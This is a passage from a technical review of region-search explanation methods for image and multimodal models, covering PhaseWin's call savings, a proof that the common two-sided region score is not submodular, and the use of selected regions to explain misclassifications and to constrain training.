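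| Data | D-RISE insertion | D-RISE deletion | Search insertion | Search deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.4412 | 0.0402 | 0.5459 | 0.0375 |
| RefCOCO | 0.6178 | 0.1605 | 0.7419 | 0.1250 |
| LVIS, rare classes | 0.2808 | 0.0289 | 0.3695 | 0.0277 |

The insertion gains are between 20 and 32 per cent, while two of the three deletion gains are below 7 per cent. In an ablation on COCO, using G(S) alone gives an insertion score of 0.5370, almost as high as with the two-sided score, but raises the deletion score from 0.0375 to 0.0799. A user who only wants a short sufficient set could therefore drop the second term and halve the number of model calls. This would work less well for LiMA's classifiers, where removing the collaboration term also lowers the insertion score considerably.

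Florence-2, a vision-language model that writes box coordinates as text, gives no confidence for its boxes, so the response is the overlap alone. On insertion, the search scores 0.776 against D-RISE's 0.748 for COCO, and 0.841 against 0.792 for RefCOCO. The gains are much larger on deletion, where lower is better. The search reduces D-RISE's score from 0.097 to 0.048 for COCO and from 0.351 to 0.116 for RefCOCO. These explanations show which regions Florence-2 needs to place a box, but not how sure it is about the object's class.

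The method also turns the order into a coloured map. The first region gets a score of zero, and each later region gets its predecessor's score minus the size of its marginal gain. This can mislead readers because a large gain pushes a region far below its predecessor. For the original photograph of the bird, the two-sided gains in greedy order are 0.77 for the beak, 0.55 for the wing and 0.12 for the background. After rescaling to between 0 and 1, the map gives the beak 1, the wing 0.18 and the background 0, so the wing looks almost as unimportant as the background. The rule doesn't affect insertion and deletion scores, which depend only on the order.

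### Caption models: token probability

A multimodal language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, extend the search to such models with a method called EAGLE. The user picks some tokens from the answer, and the response is

G(S) is the sum of the probabilities of the chosen tokens, each given the regions in S, the prompt and the earlier tokens of the original answer.

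For each masked image, the model computes the probability of the words in its original answer, without generating a new answer. EAGLE therefore needs token probabilities but no gradients. The search again maximises a two-sided score.

Some tokens hardly depend on the image. In the caption "A cat is perched on a banana tree", the model splits "perched" into "per" and "ched", and "ched" is easy to guess from the text before it. EAGLE measures how much each token depends on the image by tracking the token's probability as the search reveals the regions in order. At each step it takes the difference between the probability and its lowest value over all steps, and the influence score is the sum of these differences. If the probabilities are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3, the score is 0 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, while a token that stays at 0.95 scores 0. The sum includes the rise to 0.7, which a comparison of the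 first and last values would miss.

The influence score can miss a word's dependence on the image, because it takes the lowest value only over steps with at least one visible region. If the first region alone raises the probability of "cat" from 0.1 to 0.9 and it stays there, the score is 0. The word then appears to come from the language model's expectations, even though that region raised its probability.

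The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL 7B, an open model, on captions and on questions about images. LLaVA-CAM and IGOS++ are gradient-based methods.

| Task | Method | Insertion | Deletion | GPU memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | LLaVA-CAM | 0.5605 | 0.5464 | 47 GB | 22 s |
| Captions | IGOS++ | 0.5603 | 0.5072 | 97 GB | 63 s |
| Captions | EAGLE | 0.7006 | 0.4597 | 18 GB | 436 s |
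| Questions | LLaVA-CAM | 0.7505 | 0.7486 | 38 GB | 15 s |
| Questions | IGOS++ | 0.7394 | 0.7211 | 33 GB | 31 s |
| Questions | EAGLE | 0.7824 | 0.6996 | 17 GB | 221 s |

EAGLE also had the best insertion and deletion scores on the other three models in the paper. Its advantage in answering questions was small when the score covered the whole answer, probably because many of the words are predictable without the image. On the tokens most sensitive to the image, its insertion score was 0.590, compared with 0.497 for LLaVA-CAM. For words that name objects, EAGLE's highest-scoring point also fell inside the object considerably more often than did that of TAM, a method based on internal activations.

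EAGLE saves memory because it doesn't have to store what a backward pass needs. But seven minutes per caption is too slow for most interactive uses. The original comparison also has no black-box baseline, though Gu and colleagues later added one. On 275 COCO images with the same model, greedy search scored 0.628 on insertion and RISE 0.554, although RISE used 5,000 calls and greedy search about 2,930.

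### How PhaseWin saves model calls

Unlike greedy search, PhaseWin works in phases and rescores all the remaining regions only once per phase:

1. **Anchor.** Compute the marginal gain of every remaining region and add the region with the largest gain. This gain becomes the reference.
2. **Screening.** Compare the other gains from this scan with the reference. Regions above a set fraction of it enter a pool of candidates. Regions below a much smaller fraction drop out, and those in between wait for the next phase.
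3. **Window.** Put the candidates with the highest gains into a window, which holds 16 regions when the image has 50. Recompute the gains of only one or a few of them, since the earlier values are now out of date.
4. **Accept, postpone or exit.** If a recomputed gain is too small compared with the reference, end the phase early. Otherwise add the region, or postpone it to try others first. The gain of an added region becomes the new reference, and another candidate enters the window.
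5. **Next phase.** Return to step 1 with the regions that are waiting.

In the bird example, with illustrative thresholds of one half and one twentieth, the first scan gives two-sided gains of 0.77 for the beak, 0.57 for the wing and 0.12 for the background. The beak becomes the anchor. The wing's gain is above 0.385, half the beak's, so the wing enters the pool. The background's gain lies between the two thresholds, so PhaseWin leaves it for the next phase. The wing's recomputed gain is 0.55, so PhaseWin adds it. PhaseWin finds the same order as greedy search with five candidate evaluations instead of six.

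PhaseWin saves more calls relative to greedy search as the number of regions grows. Gu and colleagues fixed the window at 16 and explained Grounding DINO's detections. With 50 regions, PhaseWin needed 537 calls and greedy search needed 2,549. With 64 regions, they needed 707 and 4,133, and with 100 regions, 1,193 and 10,100. PhaseWin's calls grew roughly linearly, at 10.7 to 11.9 per region, as the theory predicts under assumptions about how image evidence is structured.

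The shortcut relies on previously computed gains staying roughly accurate. If a region becomes much more valuable once another is visible, screening may delay it until a later phase or drop it. In practice, Gu and colleagues set the lower threshold so low that PhaseWin rarely drops any regions.

### The trade-off between calls and insertion

These are the main results on correct predictions and captions:

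| Task and model | Greedy insertion | Greedy calls | PhaseWin insertion | PhaseWin calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.8239 | 1,736 | 0.7990 | 872 |
| ImageNet, CLIP ResNet-101 | 0.6525 | 1,737 | 0.5981 | 951 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 0.7926 | 1,744 | 0.7672 | 908 |
| COCO, Grounding DINO, 50 regions | 0.5195 | 2,549 | 0.4785 | 537 |
| COCO, Grounding DINO, 100 regions | 0.5459 | 10,100 | 0.5141 | 2,853 |
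| RefCOCO, Grounding DINO, 50 regions | 0.7278 | 2,291 | 0.7013 | 630 |
| COCO, Florence-2, 50 regions | 0.7678 | 2,548 | 0.7615 | 2,184 |
| RefCOCO, Florence-2, 50 regions | 0.8301 | 2,548 | 0.8312 | 2,349 |
| Captions, Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.6284 | 2,932 | 0.6155 | 1,402 |

Greedy search makes fewer than 2,550 calls on ImageNet, probably because the superpixel algorithm there often returns fewer than the 50 regions requested. A count of 1,736 calls corresponds to about 41 regions.

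On CLIP ViT-L/14, PhaseWin halves the number of calls and lowers the insertion score by 3 per cent. On COCO with 50 regions, it makes 79 per cent fewer calls and lowers the insertion score by 8 per cent. The deletion score worsens by a larger percentage, rising from 0.139 to 0.163 on CLIP ViT-L/14 and from 0.038 to 0.042 on COCO. PhaseWin still has a better insertion score than D-RISE on COCO (0.479 compared with 0.441), with 537 calls instead of 5,000.

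The savings on Florence-2 are only 14 and 8 per cent. Gu and colleagues link this to weaker diminishing returns in the model's response, which make gains calculated in an earlier scan less reliable.

The case for PhaseWin is weaker with 100 regions, because ordinary greedy search on 50 regions scores slightly higher with fewer calls. On COCO, greedy search reaches an insertion score of 0.520 with 2,549 calls, while PhaseWin reaches 0.514 with 2,853. The same is true of the rare classes in LVIS. The experiments also leave out older ways to speed up greedy search, such as lazy evaluation, which rescores a region only if its last known gain could still be the largest. Lazy evaluation is exact for submodular scores, and testing it on the scores used here would have been a useful comparison.

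PhaseWin also does much worse than greedy search on some images, which the averages do not show. Gu and colleagues compared the two searches on 27,000 classification explanations, including explanations of misclassified images. Greedy search scored more than 0.10 higher on insertion in 13.1 per cent of them. These cases account for 54 per cent of greedy search's total lead, summed over the images where it scored higher than PhaseWin. They are most common for CLIP ResNet-101, at 20.1 per cent, and least common for the ordinary ResNet-101, at 7.7 per cent.

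Without these cases, the average gap falls to within 0.02. But removing the largest gaps would shrink any average, and a user can't identify the affected images without also running greedy search. Gu and colleagues attribute these cases to divisions that are too fine, which scatter the evidence over many small regions with unstable gains. In the three worst cases, a coarser division brought PhaseWin close to greedy search. They didn't test whether this works for the rest of the 13 per cent.

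## 2026: the proof that the usual region score is not submodular

Greedy search over image regions achieved good insertion and deletion scores. In 2024, Chen and colleagues also claimed that it had the 1 − 1/e guarantee when used with their summed score. In June 2026, Gu and colleagues proved that the two-sided part of the summed score is submodular only if it is modular, meaning that each region adds the same amount whichever other regions are selected. Hua Zhang and Xiaochun Cao co-wrote both papers. The insertion and deletion results still stand, but they need an explanation other than the guarantee.

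### The gap in the 2024 proof

For each of their four scores, Chen and colleagues compare the gain from adding a region to a smaller subset with the gain from adding it to a larger one. For confidence, consistency and collaboration, they replace the change in the network's output with a first-order approximation, the gradient multiplied by the added region. They treat this product as roughly zero because the region is small and doesn't overlap the others. This makes both gains, and therefore their difference, about zero.

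This doesn't prove submodularity, which depends on the sign of the difference between the two gains. Gains of 0.002 and 0.003 are both about zero, but if the larger one belongs to the larger subset, submodularity fails. The gains also can't all be negligible. When all the regions are added one at a time, the gains sum to the difference in score between the black image and the full photograph, so with 25 regions the average gain is 1/25 of that difference. The proof of monotonicity in the same appendix requires the same gains to be positive. It therefore assumes that the added region contributes to the interpretation, which a region showing another animal may not do.

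The argument therefore depends on the effectiveness score, which adds up each selected region's distance to its nearest neighbour in the selection. A new region adds its own distance and shortens the distances of any regions close to it. Chen and colleagues argue that the total shortening is at least as large in a larger subset because the new region can affect more regions. But the regions in a larger subset may already have close neighbours, in which case the new region can shorten their distances only slightly.

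In one counterexample, two selected regions have feature vectors at 0 and 100 degrees in a plane. Their cosine distance is 1.174, counted once for each region, so the effectiveness score is 2.347. Adding a region at 10 degrees lowers the score to 1.030, a change of −1.317. If a region at 9 degrees is already present, the score starts at 1.042 and the same addition changes it by only −0.029. The gain is higher (less negative) for the larger subset, which violates diminishing returns. Both changes are negative, so the score isn't monotone either.

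Gu and colleagues prove that the two-sided part of the score is not submodular. Finding an error in the earlier proof did not establish this, because the score could still have been submodular.

### The complement identity

Let V be the set of all regions and G the response. The two-sided score is

F(S) = G(S) + G(V) − G(V \ S).

Some papers write 1 in place of G(V), which changes no marginal gain. If we write the same formula for V \ S and add the two, everything but G(V) cancels:

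F(S) + F(V \ S) = 2G(V).

In the bird example, 2G(V) is 1.44. The beak scores 0.77 and the other two regions together score 0.67.

Now suppose that F is submodular, and take any two subsets A and B. Submodularity applied to their complements gives

F(V \ A) + F(V \ B) ≥ F(V \ (A ∪ B)) + F(V \ (A ∩ B)).

By the identity, each F(V \ X) equals 2G(V) − F(X). Substituting this and cancelling the constants reverses the inequality:

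F(A) + F(B) ≤ F(A ∪ B) + F(A ∩ B).

This is the definition of supermodularity. F is therefore both submodular and supermodular, which makes it modular. The same steps show that a supermodular F must be modular too.

Marginal gains give a more intuitive version. The gain of a region x in F is a sum of two gains in G:

F(x | S) = G(x | S) + G(x | V \ (S ∪ {x})).

The amount a region adds to F is the sum of its gain when added to the regions already selected and its gain when added to the regions that would be left over. Exchanging these two groups leaves the sum unchanged, so a region adds as much to F when it is selected last as when it is selected first. Under diminishing returns, the amount it adds cannot rise as more regions are selected, so it must stay constant throughout.

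The bird example shows that F can fail to be submodular even when G is submodular. The wing's gain in G falls from 0.40 when nothing else is visible to 0.17 when everything else is. Its gain in F is 0.57 at the start, 0.55 after the beak is added, and 0.57 after both the beak and the background are added. The rise from 0.55 to 0.57 means F is not submodular.

The theorem holds for any network, mask or division into regions. It applies directly to Visual Precision Search, the method for object detectors, whose score is F plus a constant.

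### When the two-sided score is modular

Gu and colleagues also express the result through interactions between pairs of regions. The interaction of i and j in a context S is the change in i's gain when j joins S:

Γ(i, j | S) = G(i | S ∪ {j}) − G(i | S).

The interaction between regions i and j in G is never positive if G is submodular and never negative if G is supermodular. The interaction in F is the interaction in G in context S minus the interaction in G in the mirrored context, which contains all the regions outside S except i and j. F is modular exactly when these two interactions in G are equal for every pair of regions and every context.

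Gu and colleagues call this condition extremely restrictive, and for a real network it probably never holds exactly. But it holds whenever regions interact only in pairs, because the interaction between two regions then doesn't depend on what else is visible. In that case F is a sum of fixed weights, one per region. Each weight is the region's gain in G when added first plus its gain when added last, which for pairwise interactions is twice its Shapley value. Greedy search then finds the best subset for F at every size, as would sorting the regions once by weight.

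The best subset for F may still be a poor explanation. In the photograph with the reflected beak, the weights are 0.52 for the beak, 0.52 for its reflection and 0.40 for the wing, so the search picks the beak and its reflection, although the beak and the wing are the better pair. When the eye and the beak work only together, they have weights of 0.6 each and the background has 0.2, so the search finds the pair that greedy search on G misses. Gu and colleagues suggest that the second term of the score compensates for higher-order interactions and makes regions easier to rank. The second term cancels pairwise interactions completely, which makes complementary evidence easier to find but also removes useful information about duplicates.

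F can depart from modularity only through interactions among three or more regions. In the bird example this departure is 0.02, so F is nearly modular and still has a guarantee through weak submodularity. The submodularity ratio is lowest after the beak is selected, when the wing and the background add 0.55 and 0.10 separately but 0.67 together. The ratio is then 0.97, which gives a greedy guarantee of 62 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for a submodular score. For a real image, the ratio is as hard to compute as before and may be much lower.

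### Unequal weights and extra terms

The identity requires equal weights on the two terms. LiMA gives consistency a weight of 20 and collaboration a weight of 5, so the theorem doesn't cover its score.

Let the weights be a for the response to the selected regions and b for the response lost when they are removed. For a given pair of regions, let p be the interaction in G in some context and q the interaction in the mirrored context. The weighted score then has interactions ap − bq and aq − bp in these two contexts, and submodularity requires both to be zero or less. Combining the two conditions gives

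a²p ≤ abq ≤ b²p.

If a is larger than b, this is possible only when p is zero or negative, and by the same argument q must be too. G itself must therefore be submodular. The sizes of p and q can also differ by at most a factor of a/b, which is 4 for LiMA. If b is larger than a, G must be supermodular.

The bird meets the condition for LiMA's weights, since its interactions in mirrored contexts differ by at most a factor of 1.67 (−0.05 against −0.03). The wing's gain in the weighted score falls as submodularity requires, from 8.85 alone to 5.75 after the beak and 5.40 after the beak and the background. Unequal weights can thus restore the score's submodularity, but only if the response is already submodular, which it is not if even one pair of regions works only in combination.

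The 2024 score has equal weights on its two-sided part but adds confidence and effectiveness terms, so it needs a separate check. If we add the interactions in two mirrored contexts, the two-sided part cancels. For the score to be submodular, the extra terms must therefore have diminishing returns on average over the two contexts.

The effectiveness score can fail this as well. Suppose an image has four regions, with features at 0, 9, 10 and 100 degrees, and a single region has an effectiveness of zero. The interaction between the regions at 9 and 10 degrees is about +1.29 when the other two are selected and almost exactly zero when nothing is. The sum of these two interactions is positive, so the two-sided score plus effectiveness is not submodular for this image, whatever the network's responses are. Adding the confidence score could in principle restore submodularity, but nothing in the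 2024 proof suggests that it would.

### Tests of the response itself

With LiMA's weights, or in a search that uses G alone, it matters whether G is submodular. Gu and colleagues argue that it isn't for visual models in general, because some regions carry overlapping evidence while others are informative only together. They support this with a test based on the curve that greedy search produces.

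If G is submodular, the gains along a greedy order never rise. The region added at step t + 1 would have gained at least as much at step t, when the search chose a region with a gain at least as large. A plot of the response against the number of regions therefore never gets steeper if G is submodular, and a single step steeper than the one before it shows that G is not. A curve that never gets steeper doesn't prove submodularity, because it follows only one of very many orders. For example, the two-sided gains for the bird fall from 0.77 to 0.55 to 0.12, although F is not submodular.

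Gu and colleagues plot curves for two detectors on the same photograph. The curve for Grounding DINO bends downwards, with some local exceptions. The curve for Florence-2 bends strongly upwards, so later regions tend to add more than earlier ones. This fits PhaseWin's small savings on Florence-2.

However, the search maximised F while the curves show G, and the argument about falling gains holds only when these are the same function. In the reflected beak example, G is monotone and submodular, but a search on F selects the beak, then the reflection, then the wing, which raises G by 0.50, 0.02 and 0.20. The last gain is larger than the one before it even though G has diminishing returns. The Florence-2 curve, which comes from one photograph, is therefore suggestive evidence and not a strict refutation.

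A stricter test requires almost no extra computation. Under submodularity, a region can't add more when it joins the regions ranked before it than when it is added to a fully masked image, whatever score produced the ranking. The first step of greedy search measures the response to each region alone, so most of the numbers needed for this comparison are already available.

In the first version of LiMA, Chen and colleagues ran the method on 1,000 correctly classified images and counted how often adding a single region changed the response by more than 0.5. Such jumps were more common in large models trained on web data than in models trained on ImageNet, and especially common in ImageBind. In those cases, the 2024 proof's assumption that one region barely changes the output doesn't hold. Chen and colleagues also found drops of more than 0.5, mostly on misclassified images, each of which violates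 monotonicity of the response.

### LiMA's changed claim

In that first version, from April 2025, Chen and colleagues nonetheless repeated the claims of the 2024 paper. They also gave a bound for the bidirectional search:

F(S) ≥ (1 − 1/e − ε) · F(S*).

Here 1 − ε is the probability that the remaining regions overlap with the best subset S*, and ε shrinks as the search evaluates more candidates for the end of the order. This bound also depends on submodularity.

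If the diminishing returns came mainly from the effectiveness score, as in the 2024 proof, LiMA's weights would make the argument much weaker. LiMA weights consistency 2,000 times as heavily as effectiveness, so a tiny rise in a region's consistency gain would outweigh the drop in its effectiveness gain.

The version of October 2026 drops the claim. Chen and colleagues now describe their formulation as inspired by the marginal-gain principle of submodular optimisation, and say that it permits "redundancy, positive complementarity, and negative interference" among regions. Complementary regions have increasing returns, which submodularity rules out, and interfering regions have negative gains, which monotonicity rules out. The method still searches greedily with a composite score.

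*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (July 2026), co-written by the lead author of LiMA, also describes its search as inspired by submodular optimisation and doesn't rely on any approximation guarantee.

### PhaseWin's replacement guarantee

Gu and colleagues offer a new guarantee for PhaseWin in place of the old one. They divide the regions into q semantic blocks, which one can picture as the parts of an object, such as all the regions that show the wing. A block becomes active when the search selects any of its regions. The guarantee then needs F to be monotone and to meet three further assumptions:

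1. **Blocks dominate.** F(X) is the sum of a block score, which depends only on the active blocks, and a small remainder. The block score is monotone and submodular. No region adds more than ε to the remainder, and ε is smaller than the smallest gain from activating a block.
2. **Blocks stay available.** Until every block is active, at least one region from each inactive block remains in the search.
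3. **The scores are aligned.** There are constants such that λ₁G(X) + b₁ ≤ F(X) ≤ λ₂G(X) + b₂ for every subset X.

The analysis also supposes that every region PhaseWin adds has at least a fraction κ of the best gain available at that moment. Regions that it drops have at most a fraction ρ of the gain of the region it adds. After k regions, the score is then at least

F(S_k) ≥ C · [F(S*) − kε],

where C = [1 − (1 − κ(1 + kρ)/k)^k]/(1 + kρ).

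With κ = 1 and ρ = 0, C is the classical greedy factor, which is 67 per cent for five regions. With κ = 1/2 and ρ = 1/20, it falls to 39 per cent. The proof follows the classical one, with extra terms for imperfect choices and dropped regions. Under the alignment assumption, the result gives bounds on the response and on the insertion score.

The first assumption also explains why the search is fast. While any block is inactive, the region with the largest gain must come from an inactive block, so each phase activates at least one block. The search therefore takes at most about q + 1 phases. If q and the window size stay fixed, the number of model calls grows linearly with the number of regions.

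#### Whether the assumptions can hold

The second assumption is plausible in practice, because PhaseWin rarely drops regions. However, Gu and colleagues don't give a way to identify the blocks in a photograph, so nobody can check the assumption directly.

The third assumption always holds for some constants, but the guarantee is useful only if the constants are good, and finding the best ones requires evaluating every subset. If G is monotone, submodular and zero on the empty set, then λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 2 work with no additive constants, because removing S can't lower G by more than G(S). But in that case greedy search on G already has the 63 per cent guarantee, and running it on F instead can halve that guarantee.

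The bird example satisfies all three assumptions if each region is its own block. F lies between 1.2 and 2 times G, and ε is 0.02. Even with perfect choices at every step, the theorem guarantees a response of only 0.30 from two regions, while the search reaches 0.70.

Gu and colleagues show with an example why some alignment is necessary. Take n points in a row, and let the response G(X) be the number of neighbouring pairs with exactly one point in X. This G is submodular but not monotone. Selecting X splits the same pairs as selecting everything else, and the full set splits none, so F is zero for every subset and the search may return any order. If it selects points from left to right, the response never exceeds 1, whereas selecting every second point gives n − 1, or 48 for 49 points. The example is extreme, since no one would try to explain a class with zero response to the full image,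 but it proves that a submodular G alone isn't enough.

More seriously, the first assumption conflicts with the complement identity. If a region that shares its block with at least one other is added first, it activates the block, so its gain is larger than ε. If it is added last, its block is already active, so its gain is at most ε. But the identity requires the two gains to be equal, so the assumption can hold for F only if every block contains a single region.

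Then q equals n, and the bound on the number of model calls becomes quadratic again. Dropping the requirement that block gains exceed ε doesn't make the guarantee useful. If every block has two or more regions, the identity implies that every gain in F is at most ε. The best score for k regions is then at most kε, so the bracket in the guarantee is zero or negative and the guarantee gives no information.

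The block picture describes G much better than F. In the reflected-beak photograph, the beak and its reflection form a natural block, and whichever is added second adds only 0.02 to the response. In F, each adds 0.52 in every context. The guarantee could therefore make sense for a search that uses G alone, where alignment is automatic. Gu and colleagues mention this search as an alternative, but their experiments use F.

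The measurements of PhaseWin's speed are still solid. On captions, Gu and colleagues report that greedy search needed 2,932 calls with a coarser image division and 4,169 with a finer one, while PhaseWin needed about 1,400 with either. They interpret this as evidence that the number of calls PhaseWin needs depends on how many features the model uses, not on how many regions there are. The two runs also used language models of different sizes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of regions.

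### Finding small sufficient subsets

Monotonicity and submodularity also matter for the threshold version of the problem, which looks for a small subset whose response reaches a fixed level.

If G is monotone, n evaluations are enough to find a subset-minimal explanation, meaning one with no smaller subset that suffices. The search starts with the full image, removes each region in turn, and puts it back if the response falls below the threshold. A region that was put back can't become removable later, because removing other regions can't raise the response. Without monotonicity, removing another region, such as a distractor, may raise the response and make the first one unnecessary. Guaranteeing that no smaller subset of the explanation suffices can then require checking all of them.

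Submodularity helps with finding a subset close in size to the smallest one that reaches the threshold. If some k regions reach the threshold and G is submodular, monotone and zero on the empty set, then 3k greedy steps reach at least 95 per cent of the threshold, by the argument behind the greedy guarantee. For example, if five regions are enough, 15 greedy steps reach at least 95 per cent.

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) connects these properties to computational complexity more generally. It finds that the scores used to explain a single prediction are in general neither monotone, submodular nor supermodular, and that even simplified versions of the search are NP-hard, so they are unlikely to have an efficient exact algorithm. The corresponding scores for a model's behaviour over a whole distribution of inputs do have such properties, which allows polynomial-time algorithms with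 guarantees for several types of model. Region search explains one photograph at a time, so it falls under the harder case.

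## 2024–2026: explaining errors and constraining training with selected regions

Region search needs a target class, which can differ from the class the model predicted. Since 2024, researchers have used this to study errors by searching for the regions that would have led the model to the right answer. In 2026, two papers also used selected regions during training to change which parts of an image a model relies on.

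### Searching for the true class

Suppose a photograph of a bird also contains a cat, and the classifier outputs "cat". The response for "bird" is 0.20 on the full photograph, 0.50 with only the beak visible, and 0.70 with the beak and the wing. A search with "bird" as its target selects the beak, then the wing, then the cat, and adding the cat lowers the response to 0.20. In their 2024 method, Chen and colleagues regard the regions selected before the drop as the cause of the correct prediction and the remaining regions, here the cat, as the cause of the error.

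The procedure requires the true label, so it is useful for auditing a labelled collection but can't flag errors on new images. The deletion score is also of little use, because the response for the true class is already low on the full image. The papers therefore report the insertion score and a new measure, average highest confidence. For a single image and a limit a on the visible area,

highest confidence(a) = the largest G(P_t) over all prefixes P_t that cover at most a share a of the image,

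where G is the response for the true class and P_t contains the first t regions in the order. The reported figure is the average over all images. If the beak covers 10 per cent of the photograph and the wing 30, the highest confidence is 0.50 with a limit of 25 per cent and 0.70 with no limit. The insertion score, with equal weights, is 0.47. Highest confidence depends on one good prefix and ignores the rest of the order.

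### Results on misclassified images

The 2024 experiment used 400 bird photographs from CUB-200-2011 that a ResNet-101 had misclassified. The table also includes LiMA's later results for the same network.

| Method | Highest confidence, up to 25% of the image | Highest confidence, no limit | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSIC-Attribution | 0.1709 | 0.2493 | 0.1446 |
| HSIC-Attribution and 2024 search | 0.2430 | 0.4513 | 0.1772 |
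| 2024 search on a 10 × 10 grid, no prior map | 0.2020 | 0.5237 | 0.1519 |
| RISE | 0.2406 | 0.3807 | 0.2238 |
| LiMA, superpixels | 0.3683 | 0.6003 | 0.3694 |
| LiMA, Segment Anything | 0.3874 | 0.7916 | 0.4030 |

Chen and colleagues report an insertion gain of 18.4 per cent over HSIC-Attribution, but they divide the difference by the new score. Dividing by the old score, as is usual, gives 22.5 per cent.

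The omission of RISE from the 2024 comparison on errors matters more than this slip. Chen and colleagues included RISE when they tested LiMA. On the bird errors, RISE has a better insertion score than the 2024 search for all three networks tested. For one of them, EfficientNetV2-M, it also has a higher unlimited highest confidence (0.370 against 0.331). On ImageNet errors, the 2024 search has the better insertion score for all three models tested, but for CLIP the difference is small (0.202 against 0.183) and RISE has the higher unlimited highest confidence. So the 2024 method was not clearly the best available for errors, while LiMA beats RISE on every measure for all six models.

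Gu and colleagues also found that region search far outperformed RISE on ImageNet errors. They searched 2,000 photographs that CLIP ViT-L/14 had misclassified for regions supporting the true class. Greedy search reached an insertion score of 0.4827, PhaseWin 0.4291 and RISE 0.1990. Greedy search scored 2.4 times as high as RISE, compared with about 1.3 times on correctly classified photographs. This is probably because RISE averages over random masks, most of which leave some of the misleading evidence visible, whereas greedy search can add that evidence last.

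LiMA's results on other kinds of data are similar. For 1,000 misclassified images of lung tissue, its highest confidence was 0.692, compared with 0.517 for RISE. For sounds that ImageBind misclassified, LiMA reached 0.503, compared with 0.390 for integrated gradients, the best competitor.

### Detector failures

An object detector can fail in more ways than a classifier. It can box the wrong object, give the right object the wrong class, or miss the object. Gu and colleagues tested all three failures with Grounding DINO, dividing each image into 100 regions. Each table cell gives the insertion score, then the average highest score.

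| Failure | RISE | Greedy search | PhaseWin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object for a phrase, RefCOCO | 0.349; 0.610 | 0.498; 0.701 | 0.505; 0.712 |
| Wrong class, COCO | 0.217; 0.360 | 0.336; 0.459 | 0.302; 0.429 |
| Wrong class, LVIS rare classes | 0.125; 0.209 | 0.178; 0.261 | 0.148; 0.230 |
| Missed object, COCO | 0.154; 0.256 | 0.210; 0.301 | 0.216; 0.329 |
| Missed object, LVIS rare classes | 0.070; 0.131 | 0.116; 0.178 | 0.094; 0.155 |

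PhaseWin needed less than a third as many model calls as greedy search, yet it scored slightly higher in two of the five rows. This is possible because greedy search isn't guaranteed to find the best order.

The scores are highest when the detector chose the wrong object and lowest when it missed a rare one. A possible explanation is that a detector that boxes the wrong bird can still recognise the right one once the other bird is hidden. When the detector misses an object, hiding the surroundings often doesn't help. Its features for the object itself may be weak, in which case there is no misleading region to find.

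### Whether the remaining regions caused the error

In the example with the cat, hiding one region raises the classifier's response for "bird" from 0.20 to 0.70. This doesn't establish that the cat caused the error, because the search was for a subset that favours "bird", and with enough subsets to choose from, it might find one that favours almost any class.

A 2024 ablation gives some reason to worry about searching over more regions. Chen and colleagues searched the 400 misclassified bird images without a prior map, on grids from 5 × 5 (325 candidates to evaluate) to 12 × 12 (10,440). From the coarsest grid to the finest, the highest confidence rose from 0.451 to 0.547, but the insertion score, which depends on the order of the regions, fell from 0.171 to 0.125, below that of HSIC-Attribution with no search. However, smaller regions can also separate real evidence more cleanly, and with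 LiMA on ImageBind both measures rose as the number of regions grew from 49 to 121.

The ImageNet errors allow a more direct check because Gu and colleagues ran the search twice on the misclassified photographs, once for the true class and once for the class the model predicted.

| Target, CLIP ViT-L/14 | Greedy insertion | Greedy highest confidence | RISE insertion | RISE highest confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
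| True class | 0.483 | 0.743 | 0.199 | 0.454 |
| Wrong prediction | 0.684 | 0.893 | 0.413 | 0.747 |

The highest confidence for the true class averages 0.743. Since no probability exceeds 1, at most 52 per cent of the photographs can have a highest confidence of 0.5 or less for that class. The same calculation gives at most 22 per cent for the wrong class. So in at least a quarter of the photographs, one subset gives the true class a probability above 0.5 and another does the same for the wrong class. The model can therefore give a class a high probability on a subset and still predict a different class on the full image.

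This still doesn't measure how easily the search can find support for an arbitrary class, because the photograph shows the true class and the model prefers the predicted one. The missing control is to run the same search, with the same regions, mask and number of calls, for wrong classes unrelated to the photograph, such as "teapot" and "tractor" in the bird and cat example. If the search also reached 0.70 for "teapot", we could learn almost nothing about the error from its success with "bird". If the score for "teapot" stayed near 0.05, the visible regions would contain evidence specific to birds.

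A fair version of this control would also include some wrong classes with about the same probability as the true class on the full image, since the true class often starts with an advantage over an unrelated class such as "teapot". Testing five unrelated classes on each of 200 photographs would take a manageable 1,000 searches, half as many as Gu and colleagues ran for the true class with greedy search on this model alone. Gu and colleagues don't report such a control, and neither do Chen and colleagues in the 2024 paper or in LiMA.

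Even with a successful control, the size of the remaining area would still be a problem. On ImageNet images that CLIP misclassifies, LiMA with superpixels reaches an average highest confidence of 0.568 with at most a quarter of the image visible. An explanation based only on this result would attribute the error to the hidden area, which is at least three quarters of the image. To find a more specific cause, one would look for the smallest area whose removal corrects the prediction and compare it with random areas of the same size.

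The current version of LiMA makes a more limited claim. Chen and colleagues mark the point in the reveal order where the true class overtakes the wrong one, and call the regions revealed up to that point "model-level counterfactual evidence, not … formally identified causes". This means that showing the model only these regions would have changed its answer. The experiments support this limited claim, but they also write in the same paper that the method can "pinpoint the causes of the model's incorrect predictions".

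### Penalising regions outside a prior

A classifier can also be right for a bad reason, such as recognising birds by the branches they sit on. In *Where Not to Learn*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this during training. They assume each training image comes with a human prior, such as a mask or box around the object, and penalise the network when region search selects regions outside it. LiMA has the same lead author.

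The method runs the search every tenth training step, on the images that the network classifies correctly with a confidence above 0.75. It divides each image into 50 regions and selects at most ten, stopping early if the network reaches a confidence of 0.8 on the selected regions alone. The search maximises the two-sided score, F(S) = G(S) + 1 − G(V \ S).

Let v_1 be the first region selected and S_r the first r regions. The method adds two penalties to the ordinary training loss:

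deviation = F({v_1}) if v_1 lies outside the prior, and 0 otherwise,

redundancy = the sum of max{0, F(S_r) − F(S_{r−1})} over all later steps r that add a region outside the prior.

Each penalty has a weight of 0.5. Suppose the search selects a branch with a score of 0.9, then the beak, then a leaf that raises the score by 0.1. The beak adds no penalty, the deviation penalty is 0.9, and the redundancy penalty is 0.1, so the weighted penalties add 0.5 to the loss.

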